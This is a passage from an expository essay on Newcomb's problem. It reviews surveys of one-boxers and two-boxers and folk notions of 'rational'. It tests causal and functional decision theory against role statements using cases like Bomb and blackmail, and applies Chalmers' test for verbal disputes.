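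Someone who takes one box may not accept EDT. Dilip Ninan argued in 2014 that anyone facing the problem should think it at least slightly possible that her choice affects the contents of the box. Let *c* be the probability of such an effect, and suppose that if it exists, the contents always match the choice. By taking one box, she then gains 999,000 dollars with probability *c* and loses 1,000 dollars with probability 1 − *c*, so if *c* is above 0.001, she should take one box even by CDT's standard. Ninan also observes that people lose the inclination to one-box in medical cases with a similar structure, which is hard to explain if they are following EDT.

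Many two-boxers do not seem to reason like causal theorists either. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. James Joyce argues that a causal theorist can hope to learn that she took one box, since that would mean she is almost certainly rich, and still take both when she chooses. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the thousand dollars. They may have thought they were being asked whether they stood by their choice. If not, few of them were separating good news from good effects, a distinction that causal theorists consider crucial.

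### What philosophers would choose

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a 2020 follow-up to their 2009 survey. They asked professional philosophers whether they accepted or leaned towards taking one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Two online essays, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* and *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, give the figures for specialists and some other groups.

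| Group | People | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, first survey | 217 | 18% | 16% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 31 | 26% | 61% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Users of the LessWrong forum, 2012 | 1,183 | 61% | 7% |

Everyone else gave some other answer or none. The figures for 2009 and 2020 are not directly comparable, because the later survey covered many more departments and made it easier to endorse several answers. The 2020 figures also leave out people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough, about 40% of the 1,785 who completed the survey. When Bourget and Chalmers compared similar departments like for like, the question about Newcomb's problem was not among the ten whose answers changed most.

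Decision theorists favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem much more strongly than other philosophers do. Studying the arguments may have persuaded them, or people who already favour taking both boxes may be more likely to become decision theorists. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations because they did not follow students through their training.

LessWrong users, many of whom have also read a good deal about the problem, favour one box even more strongly. In 2012, 90% of those who chose a side were one-boxers. Yudkowsky had argued for one-boxing on the site, and nearly everything posted there about decision theory argued for it or assumed it. A large majority in a well-read group can therefore reflect what its members have read.

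Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls on Newcomb's problem they could find. According to *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, professional philosophers tended to favour taking two boxes and other groups one box, and the polls with the most respondents were closest to an even split. One commenter suggested that people often hear the question as "do you think you can fool the predictor?" Another reader replied that academic decision theorists know they cannot, but most still take both boxes.

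### "Rational" and "reasonable"

Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, studied how people understand the word "rational". They distinguish two standards of good judgment. Rationality requires a person to get as much as possible of what she prefers, whatever the social setting, while reasonableness requires her to balance her preferences against norms that take other people into account. Suppose a woman who wants only money can divide 100 dollars between herself and a stranger however she likes. It would be rational for her to keep everything, but it might be more reasonable to share.

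Grossmann and colleagues found that laypeople understand rationality much as economists do, but favour reasonableness as a separate standard. In economic and social disputes, people strategically preferred a rational person to represent their own side and a reasonable person to represent the other.

This affects which statements belong on a theorist's list. "If an act is rational, that counts in its favour" can stay, because a consideration in favour of an act can still be outweighed. But the theorist cannot assume that people who say somebody *should* do something are calling it rational. If they say that Mary should keep her side of the deal once Peter has trusted her, they may mean that doing so would be reasonable.

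The distinction probably explains less about Newcomb's problem, where the choice need not affect anybody else. It also doesn't settle the main dispute, because people who share the standard of rationality can still disagree about what a chooser should hold fixed. Ordinary speakers could therefore share a fairly definite concept of rationality that doesn't determine whether to take one box or both.

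It is also unclear whether people use "rational" for acts, for persons or for dispositions, which are settled tendencies to choose in a certain way. Participants who choose a rational person to represent them are judging a person, whereas a causal theorist in front of the boxes is judging an act. If ordinary speakers call a person rational when that person's dispositions serve him or her well, they could consistently call a one-boxer a rational person and two-boxing a rational act. A researcher could test this by giving all participants the same story and asking some whether the chooser is rational and others whether the choice is. The polls on Newcomb's problem do not distinguish these uses, because respondents only had to pick an option.

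### Three explanations of the disagreement

Disagreement about whether one-boxing is rational could have three explanations, each of which predicts different results. The word may be too vague to settle the case, people may be using it for different concepts, or they may share a concept and one side may be wrong about what it implies.

| Explanation | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
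| The word is vague | People hesitate, change their answers from one occasion to the next, or accept either verdict |
| People have different concepts | Each person is consistent across many cases, and the dispute fades once both sides spell out what they mean |
| One side is mistaken about a shared concept | People who understand the story move towards the same answer as they consider more arguments |

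Some of the evidence is consistent with "rational" being vague. The proportion of one-boxers fell from 85% to 34% after small changes to an experiment, but different people took part in the two versions, so the fall does not show that anyone was undecided. One person who discussed Oesterheld and Treutlein's polls said that their own answer depended on how the problem was presented.

Other evidence suggests that many people are sure of their answer. Nozick's friends and students found the answer obvious, and most respondents to a small LessWrong poll were at least 99% confident in one-boxing. Of 22 decision theorists in the departments used for comparison with 2009, only one accepted a combination of views and two were undecided. People are usually less sure about borderline cases of vague words. For example, if asked whether a man of middling height is tall, few people would think either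 answer silly. But someone can be certain what to do and still be unsure whether to call it rational. To test for vagueness, researchers would need to ask the same people about the word more than once.

Testing whether people have different concepts of rationality would require each person's verdicts on several problems, such as the standard boxes, the transparent boxes, the gum problem and Parfit's traveller. The question about the morning after is a limited test of one version of this explanation, in which two-boxers judge an act by its effects and one-boxers judge it by how welcome the news of it would be. If that version were right, two-boxers should have answered the two questions differently, but only 5 of the 61 in the second experiment did. This is weak evidence against it, since neither question included the word "rational".

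Researchers have looked more directly for mistakes. Shafir and Tversky, like the later experimenters, tried to rule out one possible mistake, the belief that the choice can influence what is in the box. But that is a mistake about the facts of the story. If someone believes it and takes one box, a causal theorist should agree with her reasoning, so her choice gives no reason to think that she has misunderstood rationality.

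A better test for a mistake about the concept would ask people who understand the story which act is rational, randomly assign them to study either the arguments or an unrelated subject, and then ask again. Random assignment would remove the doubt about whether specialists already favoured two boxes before they studied the problem. Lasting agreement among those who had studied both sides would support the third explanation. Existing surveys show little sign of movement towards agreement. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of philosophers who took part in both surveys, and most changes across all the questions were under 2 percentage points.

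### Does "rational" correspond to a single precise concept?

In the 2018 exchange, the critic's side claimed that the ordinary word "rational" matches no single precise concept, since some people will think it correct to call one-boxing rational and others will not. That prediction is plausible, but the polls do not confirm it, because they record what people choose rather than what they call rational. A person who takes one box on impulse might later agree that doing so was irrational.

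The claim is almost certainly true if it means only that no exact definition fits every ordinary use of the word. The same is true of "fish" and "hard", yet people still find some definitions of these words better than others. A stronger claim, that ordinary usage gives no reason to prefer one definition of a rational chooser to another, would matter much more if true. The findings of Grossmann and colleagues count against it, because people who connect rationality with getting what one prefers have a reason to reject the alphabetical rule. But the findings do not give them a reason to prefer either EDT or CDT over the other, so the critic may be right about the definitions in dispute.

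What most people choose would not settle which decision theory to adopt. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* considers an argument with three premises: most people take one box, this choice reveals an evidential intuition, and a widespread intuition is a reason to adopt a theory that fits it. The second experiment casts doubt on the first premise, and Ninan's argument casts doubt on the second. The third is also open to question, since psychologists have found that people make systematic errors in many kinds of decision.

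Nozick drew a different lesson from the disagreement. In 1993, he argued for a theory that combines causal and evidential reasoning, partly because Newcomb's problem prompts both kinds of intuition. His argument would be less persuasive if people took one box only because they misunderstood the story. But a third of the participants in the second experiment still refused the thousand dollars after answering every question about the payoffs correctly, and about a fifth of decision theorists, who know the story well, also favour one box.

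## Putting rival definitions through the test

The alphabetical rule was an easy case. Causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are serious rivals, and their supporters share many beliefs about what a definition of "rational" should satisfy. Under CDT's definition, a rational agent performs the act with the best expected effects. Under FDT's, she performs the act that would be the best output of her decision function. Four role statements bring out the difference:

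- Rational agents do well by their own aims.
- More knowledge does not hurt a rational agent.
- A rational agent does not knowingly take the worse option.
- Advice about what is rational concerns something the person can do.

At first sight, the statements about aims and knowledge favour FDT, while those about worse options and advice favour CDT.

### Doing well by one's own aims

One-boxers have an argument against two-boxers, known as "Why ain'cha rich?" Everyone in front of the boxes wants as much money as possible. People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, people who take both usually leave with a thousand, and both groups know this in advance. So by the only standard either group cares about, the one-boxers choose better.

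Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that if somebody predicts behaviour well and pays richly for irrational behaviour, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis added in 1981 that two-boxers never chose to go without the million, because by the time they chose, there was no million for them to take. In James Joyce's fuller version, which Yudkowsky quotes, Rachel has taken the thousand dollars, and Irene, who refused it and is rich, asks whether Rachel wishes she were like her. Rachel admits that she does, but she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice. Rachel knew she was the type who takes the money, and that the predictor knew it too, so a thousand dollars was the most she could get. Similarly, a careful investor who starts with 1,000 dollars can envy a careless heir who starts with a million and still think herself the better investor.

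Yudkowsky replies that Irene only had to be someone who takes one box, for any reason at all, so her advantage is not like a gene or an inheritance. In the gum problem, people without the harmful gene do better whatever they decide. Chappell disagrees in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, arguing that Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice. Rachel would do best if she had a one-boxer's disposition when the predictor examined her and then took both boxes, leaving with 1,001,000 dollars, though a good predictor seldom lets anyone do this.

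The claim that the predictor rewards irrationality also needs support from outside Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this claim can explain why a theory that does badly in other problems does well in this one. They think it may apply to evidential decision theory (EDT), since an EDT agent doesn't smoke in the smoking lesion problem. But an FDT agent does smoke, so a critic can't use that problem to show that she is irrational. If the critic's only evidence is that she takes one box, the critic is assuming the conclusion.

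Lewis's reply is less convincing when the causal theorist could have kept her money. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described such a case in 2021. A seller offers two closed boxes for 1 dollar each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has forecast her choice with 75% accuracy and put 3 dollars in each box he expected her to leave. At least one box must therefore contain money, so she must give one of them at least an even chance of containing it. If she is a causal theorist, she values that box at 1.50 dollars or more and buys it. But the box she buys contains money only a quarter of the time, so she loses 25 cents on average when she could have bought neither. Her best answer is that a friend who could see inside the boxes would always find one worth buying.

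Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests that the two sides have different experiments in mind. A researcher who tests a drug varies the treatment, controls for other causes of recovery and records who gets better. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment, but has to decide what to vary:

- **The act.** The theorist holds fixed everything that the act does not affect, including the forecast. People who take both boxes then get 1,000 dollars more than they would have got by taking one.
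- **The decision theory.** The theorist gives some people a theory that recommends one box and others a theory that recommends both, and then lets the predictor examine them. People with the one-boxing theory tend to get a million dollars, and people with the two-boxing theory a thousand.

Both experiments measure effects, so someone can prefer to vary the theory without accepting EDT. Greene argues that, on this view, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary, not how to define expected utility.

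Greene defends "success-first" theories, whose proponents find out what works and then look for principles to explain it. One inspiration is the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, so players who followed it would choose at random and win half the time. In fact, a large majority say heads. If 80% did, two strangers would match 68% of the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule people can find for such a game is rational, whatever its justification.

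Greene holds that success in a single problem does not vindicate a decision theory. EDT agents get rich in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem but not when both boxes are transparent, so their winnings in the ordinary version are not enough.

Success also depends partly on luck and on true beliefs, neither of which should count towards an agent's rationality. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, therefore treats rationality as a conditional kind of reliability: rational decisions reliably produce what the agent values, given what she believes. In the later paper, the theorist tests a theory by imagining a situation that removes the effects of any mistakes in the agent's beliefs. If the agent thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time, the test uses a predictor with that accuracy, even if the real one only guesses.

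Sjölander proposes a measure of performance based on imposing one theory on a whole population, and a new theory, "personal decision theory", that is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. Anyone who applies such a measure to Newcomb's problem must specify when people adopt the theory. If everyone adopts a one-boxing theory before the forecast, the predictor fills the boxes. If they adopt it afterwards, and the predictor did not foresee the change, the only effect is that each person loses 1,000 dollars.

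A causal theorist can also question whether one-boxers would do better over a lifetime. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon has worked out what the chooser would do in the ordinary problem, and puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, because the contents don't depend on the present choice. Those who would take both in the ordinary problem get 1,001,000 dollars, and those who would take one get 1,000. With perfect forecasts, someone who faced each problem once would collect 1,002,000 dollars as a two-boxer and 1,001,000 as a one-boxer. Schwarz argues that we can't say which disposition pays better unless we know which problem is more common.

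Newcomb's Revenge falls outside Yudkowsky and Soares's class of fair problems, because the payoff depends on a choice in some other problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between it and the fair problems, since each demon favours people with a certain disposition. A reader of the essay gave what seems a better answer, that people often decide whether to trust someone by judging what she would do with their trust, as the driver does with Parfit's traveller. Few people, the reader added, reward the untrustworthy. Schwarz accepts that problems like the traveller's might be common if people cared only about things like money, but says real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputation.

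*On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay by the same philosopher, suggests using this fact to design successful agents. Suppose two prisoners who think alike get 5 years each if both confess and 1 year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. If each cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, a CDT agent has reason to stay silent, because confessing can raise their total sentence from 2 years to 10 and can never lower it. This is a good design, but it succeeds by changing what the agent wants, so it does not show that CDT serves selfish prisoners well by the aims they already have.

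The essay also describes a man for whom FDT seems to do badly. He knows having children would make him miserable, and he believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he has children, and he leads a worse life than a CDT agent would in his place. Yudkowsky and Soares could instead compare him with a CDT agent whose father also followed CDT, but that agent would probably never have been born. A causal theorist will object that the son had no influence over his father, so his father's choice should not count towards the success of his own.

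### More knowledge should not hurt

People usually like to know more before they choose, because they can ignore whatever doesn't help. Yudkowsky gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which a causal theorist would pay to stay ignorant. In 90% of games, the predictor follows its forecast and fills the box or leaves it empty before the choice. In the other 10%, it waits until the chooser has committed to a choice, then fills the box only if she took one box. Suppose its forecasts are never wrong.

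If the causal theorist does not know when the predictor moves, she takes one box. Her choice has a 10% chance of causing the predictor to put in $1,000,000, an expected gain of $100,000, whereas taking both boxes gains her only $1,000. The predictor also foresees her choice when it moves first, so she gets $1,000,000 in every game.

Now suppose that before any forecast, a friend offers to tell her whether the predictor will move first. If it will, she will take both boxes, and the predictor will leave the opaque one empty. If it will wait, she will take one box and get the million. So if she accepts the offer, she can expect

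0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,900 dollars

She can work this out beforehand, so she should be willing to pay up to $899,100 to keep her friend quiet. Yudkowsky thinks that paying to avoid the truth is a terrible sign in a decision theory. An FDT agent takes one box whatever the friend tells her, so she loses no money by hearing it.

The causal theorist can answer that she loses money because of the forecast, not because of what she knows. Suppose the friend tells her in secret, after any forecast is complete, and the predictor did not expect this. The predictor will have forecast one-boxing and filled the box. If she learns that the predictor has already moved, she can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

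| Average winnings | Told nothing | Told before the forecast | Told secretly after the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | 1,000,000 | 100,900 | 1,000,900 |
| FDT agent | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,900 |

The FDT agent also gains from the secret, provided she knows it is a secret. The predictor didn't foresee the conversation, so its forecast doesn't depend on how she would respond to it, and she has no reason to leave the thousand dollars behind.

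Knowledge can harm people in ordinary life too, when others respond to it. A bank clerk may prefer not to know the combination of the safe, because robbers have no reason to threaten someone who can't open it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents never assign a negative value to information. But if the robbers threaten everyone who knows the combination, regardless of who would give in, a clerk who follows FDT will also prefer not to know it. The statement about knowledge therefore needs an exception for such cases, whichever definition is right.

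The two sides disagree about how wide the exception should be. Yudkowsky grants that a CDT agent never loses by learning more in action-determined problems, where nothing about the agent matters except what she has already done. A causal theorist could restrict the statement to such problems. A one-boxer will say that this excuses too much, because the clerk can't protect herself by deciding to use the combination differently, whereas the causal theorist could avoid her entire loss by taking one box after she hears the news. The causal theorist thinks taking one box would throw away 1,000 dollars after the predictor had settled what was in the box.

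### Knowingly taking the worse option

Looking into the boxes before choosing is another way to learn more. With a 99% predictor, looking would cost an EDT agent 979,000 dollars on average. An FDT agent would still take one box, and many causal theorists think this is her clearest mistake.

Gibbard and Harper imagined a million people who each learn what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the other thousand dollars, which they can see. Ten thousand of them find a million dollars, and only 100 of these also take the thousand. The other 9,900 leave it, explaining that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires.

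A CDT agent never does this. An FDT agent does, but she denies that taking both boxes is better. She reasons that if her decision function recommended it, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty.

*On Functional Decision Theory* objects that this misuses the word "would". If the second box is empty and we ask what would happen if the chooser took only that box, the natural answer in English is that she would get nothing. When the predictor is very reliable, people can also take the question to be about what must have been different earlier for her to make that choice, and answer that she would get a million. The philosopher Terry Horgan has pointed out this reading, but it is less natural when the predictor makes more mistakes. The essay recommends that defenders of FDT stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and speak only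 of what would be the case if FDT recommended a different act. This would make the theory clearer, but it would also concede that FDT agents knowingly take the worse option in the usual sense of "worse".

Even so, some people find the choice reasonable. Schwarz reports that in one undergraduate class, few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT agents do. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent. This is only one class, and the discussion may have influenced the answers, but it suggests that the verdict on transparent boxes is too controversial to go on the list of role statements.

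FDT seems harder to defend when the agent has more to lose. In a case from *On Functional Decision Theory*, an agent can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer 1 dollar. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. The victim will never face a similar threat again, and refusing would not deter anyone else. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. The essay says it would be insane not to pay, but also says that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

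How reliable the blackmailer has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose that ruin costs a million dollars, that the blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay, and that he is wrong with probability *e*. A person who would refuse expects to lose 1,000,000*e* dollars, and a person who would pay expects to lose 1 − *e* dollars. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if he is wrong less than about once in a million cases. If he is wrong more often, an FDT agent pays too. When she does refuse, the main reason for refusing is that someone who would refuse probably won't be threatened, which doesn't help her once she has been.

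The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme case, called Bomb. A woman must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor that died long ago simulated her choice and put the bomb in the left box only because it expected her to take the right one. It left a note explaining this. Its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

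A CDT agent pays the 100 dollars and lives. An FDT agent takes the left box. A policy of taking the left box, even when she sees a bomb in it, kills her in only one case in 10²⁴, while a policy of avoiding the bomb costs 100 dollars every time. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. But she can already see the bomb, so she knows that following the policy will kill her this time.

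Defenders of FDT reply that almost nobody with her disposition sees such a bomb. Among a trillion trillion people of each kind, about one FDT agent would die, while all the CDT agents would pay 100 dollars. Someone choosing between the two dispositions beforehand might well accept that risk. Another reply is that she can't be sure she isn't the simulation. If she is, taking the left box would save the real woman 100 dollars. Her choice would then have an ordinary causal effect on the forecast, so a causal theorist could consider it too.

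The comparison of large groups is a good argument for having the disposition. It does not show that the woman in front of the bomb is choosing the better option, and most people would probably say she is not. Supporters of FDT can ask people to revise this judgement, as Yudkowsky does with the transparent boxes. But they would then have to give up the statement about worse options or change what "worse" means.

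### Advice that a person can follow

One explanation of the disagreement is that one-boxers are answering a different question. According to the critic's side in the 2018 exchange, "take one box" really means "you should have been another sort of person", which is no use to someone already in front of the boxes. *On Functional Decision Theory* similarly argues that a blackmail victim who has already received the threat can no longer choose not to receive it.

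The claim about the boxes is too strong if taken literally. A person in front of them can take just one, in the ordinary sense that nothing stops her. The causal theorist only denies that doing so will put money in it. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish having no choice about one's decision procedure from having no choice about one's actions. In their view, a person only has to predictably take one box to get the million.

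Suppose an adviser persuades a hesitant chooser to take one box at the last minute. A predictor that is right 99% of the time will usually have foreseen the conversation and its result, so most people who follow the advice will get rich. The causal theorist can agree, but will add that these people were always going to listen. Their boxes were full before the adviser spoke, so the advice cost each of them a thousand dollars. Both sides agree that the chooser can follow the advice, but they disagree about whether she has a good reason to.

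Schwarz allows that a rational person might take one box, but not that she could rationally decide to when she faces the boxes. Before the forecast, she should bind herself to one-boxing if she can. Her later self is then an automaton in Schwarz's sense, carrying out the plan without making a decision. Yudkowsky points out that a causal theorist who can make firm resolutions has reason to resolve to do whatever Gloria would do in every decision-determined problem. From then on she would act as Gloria does. But she has to make the resolution before the predictor examines her, whereas Gloria needs no warning because she chooses this way when she faces the problem.

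Chappell uses a variation on one of Parfit's stories to separate good dispositions from rational acts. Tom always carries out his threats, even when this harms him, and everyone can tell. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe obeys. Later Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and Tom, who can see the change, leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental lapse and threatens him again. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb kills them both. Chappell concludes that it was good for Joe to have the disposition to ignore threats but foolish to act on it.

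One reader objected that timeless and updateless decision theory are for situations in which the world responds only to what a person would do, not to why she would do it. This is a good answer to another of Chappell's examples, a demon that tortures anyone who is too rational. It does not help with Joe, because Tom usually responds to what Joe would do. A better defence is that Joe could not have had the disposition without being willing to act on it. If he would give in whenever Tom made a mistake, he would not be someone who ignores all threats. But this shows only that the disposition and the act are inseparable, not that both are rational.

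Everyone needs to distinguish a useful disposition from a rational choice in some cases. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill a woman's daughter unless the woman chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order. It can read her thoughts, so picking the right box for any other reason will not save her daughter. She should make herself into someone who chooses alphabetically if she can, but Yudkowsky does not conclude that this is a rational way to choose. He separates the disposition from the rational choice because the superintelligence is responding to how she thinks. A causal theorist also separates them when a predictor responds to what an agent will do.

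Another reason FDT's advice is hard to follow is that nobody has a general method for supposing that a fixed function has a different output. *On Functional Decision Theory* asks why the agent does not instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. Such agents are possible, so the supposition would not contradict mathematics. It would also make the advice sound more like advice about what kind of person to be, and bring FDT closer to a theory of commitment.

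CDT's advice can be hard to follow too, because it can give a chooser reason to abandon whichever choice she expects to make. In a problem from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the predictor may have already set the contents of the opaque box based on its forecast, or it may wait and respond to the actual choice. A second predictor, with a perfect record, tells the chooser that either she will take both boxes and the first predictor has yet to act, or she will take only the opaque box and the first predictor has already acted. If she expects to take both, her choice will determine what goes into the opaque box, so by CDT she should take only that box. If she expects to take only the opaque box, its contents are already fixed, so she should take both.

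Some causal theorists say she should adjust her expectations until neither act seems better. Let *q* be the probability she gives to taking both boxes. Taking one box instead of both gains her 999,000 dollars with probability *q* and loses her 1,000 dollars with probability 1 − *q*. The expected gain equals the expected loss when *q* is 0.001. At that point she is almost certain that she will take one box, but CDT gives her no reason to prefer it.

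### Passes, failures and contested entries

| Role statement | CDT | FDT | Does the entry depend on a prior view of rationality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agents do well by their own aims | Contested: does better in Newcomb's problem if we vary the act, worse if we vary the theory | Contested: does better if we vary the theory, worse if we vary the act | Yes, because people have to decide what to vary |
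| More knowledge does not hurt a rational agent | Fails in Yudkowsky's case | Passes in Yudkowsky's case, fails for the bank clerk | The losses do not, but whether they count against the theory does |
| A rational agent does not knowingly take the worse option | Passes | Fails in Bomb, in the usual sense of "worse" | Only if we replace the usual sense with FDT's |
| Advice concerns something the person can do | Passes in Newcomb's problem, contested in Bostrom's | Passes if she only has to be able to perform the act, otherwise contested | Yes, if the act also has to bring about the benefit |

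CDT's failure on knowledge and FDT's failure on worse options depend least on the view one already holds. Both sides agree that the informed causal theorist can expect only 100,900 dollars and that the woman who takes the left box will die, but they disagree about how serious these failures are. A causal theorist has to narrow the statement about knowledge to exclude the first case, and a supporter of FDT has to give up or reinterpret the statement about worse options to excuse the second.

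Under the test procedure, each side should have marked, before it saw the results, the statements it could give up. People who already know these cases can no longer do that. A researcher could instead show both statements to people who have never heard of Newcomb's problem and ask which they would sooner give up.

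## What to do when more than one definition passes

Suppose half the people in such a study would rather give up the statement about knowledge, and half would rather give up the statement about worse options. CDT and FDT would then fit the ordinary meaning of "rational" equally well, but they would still recommend opposite choices about the boxes. Some philosophers would conclude that the two sides are arguing only about a word. Others would give each theory its own name, deny that the question has an answer, or say that it was never a question about definitions.

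### Barring the disputed word

In 1907, William James described an argument about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks round a tree while the squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. He goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. The people arguing agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

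Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, published in 2011, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. He recommends a test that does not require anyone to define the expression:

1. Bar both sides from using the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it over which they still disagree. This disagreement must be part of the original one, so that settling it would lead reasonable people to settle the original dispute too, and it must not be about a word.
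3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it was verbal, unless the language has simply run out of words in which to state the disagreement.

People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find nothing left to dispute once they stop using the word "planet". The result is less predictable for free will. Suppose one philosopher thinks free will is compatible with determinism and another denies it. Without the words "free will", they may still disagree about whether anyone would be morally responsible in a deterministic world. Or they may agree about how much responsibility people would have, and differ only over whether that is enough to be called "free will".

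When two sides offer rival definitions, Chalmers replaces the disputed word with a new term for each. We can call an act rational-C if it has the best expected effects, and rational-F if it would be the best output of the chooser's decision function. With a 99% predictor, a one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree on all of the following:

- Taking both boxes is rational-C, and taking one box is rational-F.
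- People who take one box win 990,000 dollars on average, and people who take both win 11,000.
- Everyone who takes one box leaves 1,000 dollars behind.
- Someone who would otherwise take both boxes would gain by binding herself to one-boxing before the forecast.

So far, the dispute looks verbal, as the critic in the 2018 exchange believed. If it is, Cohnitz (2020) argues in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that it should be declared over. But *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who makes this charge against philosophers has a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers are known for expressing their thoughts carefully. Decision theorists have written out their definitions as formulas, and each side can calculate the other's verdict, so they are unlikely to have merely misunderstood each other.

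They could understand each other perfectly and still argue over which act is *really* rational. Chalmers thinks that little depends on a question of this form once people agree about everything else. It might be about how a community uses a word, which linguists and psychologists can investigate. Or it might be about how people ought to use the word, which he accepts sometimes matters. Whether people count an act as torture can greatly affect their attitude to it, even if they know what happened. The word "rational" has some of this influence. If every adviser and textbook used it for rational-C acts, more people would probably take both boxes.

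Chalmers suggests asking which concept can play which role, and he expects that for most philosophical words, several concepts will each play some role well. This resolves part of the dispute. Someone choosing a program to install before the forecast can judge it by its results, and a critic who judges a single act by its effects need not disagree with them. But supporters of CDT and FDT both claim to advise the person in front of the boxes, who can't follow both.

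### The tree that falls unheard

Yudkowsky considers ending the argument in much the same way, by comparing it to the question of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. The tree makes the air vibrate, but nobody has the experience of hearing it. Anyone who knows both facts can predict that a seismograph needle will move, and that a device for detecting the experience of hearing in people's brains will not light up. They learn nothing more by asking whether there was a "sound". The word is useful when the facts are still unknown, for example if someone asks whether a computer program failed with a beep or crashed silently.

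Yudkowsky offers two statements about Newcomb's problem that parallel the facts about the tree. The first is that CDT leads to taking both boxes. The second is that a CDT agent will switch to a procedure that takes one box if she can modify herself, expects to face the problem, considers it in advance, and does not value her current procedure for its own sake. People who accept both statements could declare a stalemate and stop asking whether taking both boxes is rational.

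He rejects this stalemate because two readers could accept both statements and still choose differently in front of the boxes. He calls this a difference in actions, which need not come from a difference in beliefs or morals. If lives depended on the choice, each reader might still hope to persuade the other by reasoned argument. People who disagree about the word "sound" have no such reason to keep arguing, because they would act the same way in the forest.

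People can act differently without disagreeing. One diner orders soup and another orders salad, and neither thinks the other has made a mistake. Differences in taste don't explain Newcomb's problem, since everyone wants the money, but two people with their own pairs of boxes could still each choose their own way. They can't if they share a single choice. Suppose two sisters win one turn at the game after the predictor has filled the boxes, and they will split the winnings. They have to hand in one form, but one wants to tick "one box" and the other "both boxes". Telling them that one-boxing is rational-F and two-boxing is rational-C won't help, because they already know this and still have to fill in the form.

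The sisters can state their disagreement without the word "rational" by arguing over what they should do. But "should" is close in meaning to "rational" here, so under the test we must bar it too. If we replace it with "should-C" and "should-F", the sisters again agree on every sentence but still tick different boxes.

Chalmers finds the same pattern in ethics. A follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences, may agree on every non-moral fact about an act and disagree about whether it is right. If they stop using "right", they can still argue about what people ought to do, but if they also stop using "ought", they soon have no way to state the disagreement. Chalmers thinks they have run out of vocabulary because "ought" expresses a concept too basic to explain in other terms. He therefore does not conclude that their disagreement was verbal, and he calls such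 disputes bedrock disputes.

He adds that this claim is seldom plausible. If two people agree on everything else about an object and argue over whether it is a car, their dispute is verbal. On his approach, "rational" is probably not a bedrock word, because we can explain what is at issue by asking what a person ought to do. The "ought" in that explanation may be a bedrock word. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against someone who denies that any concepts are more basic than others. The sisters' form is some evidence for his view in this case, since it shows that a practical conflict can remain even when no words are left for stating it.

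Yudkowsky hopes that an attractive theory, based on simple general principles, could prevent a bedrock dispute. It would agree with CDT in action-determined problems and with Gloria in decision-determined ones. CDT would then be a special case of the new theory, and people could say with confidence that taking one box is rational. A causal theorist need not accept that CDT would be a special case. She thinks CDT already covers Newcomb's problem, so a theory that recommends one box contradicts CDT rather than extending it.

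### Separate names for separate theories

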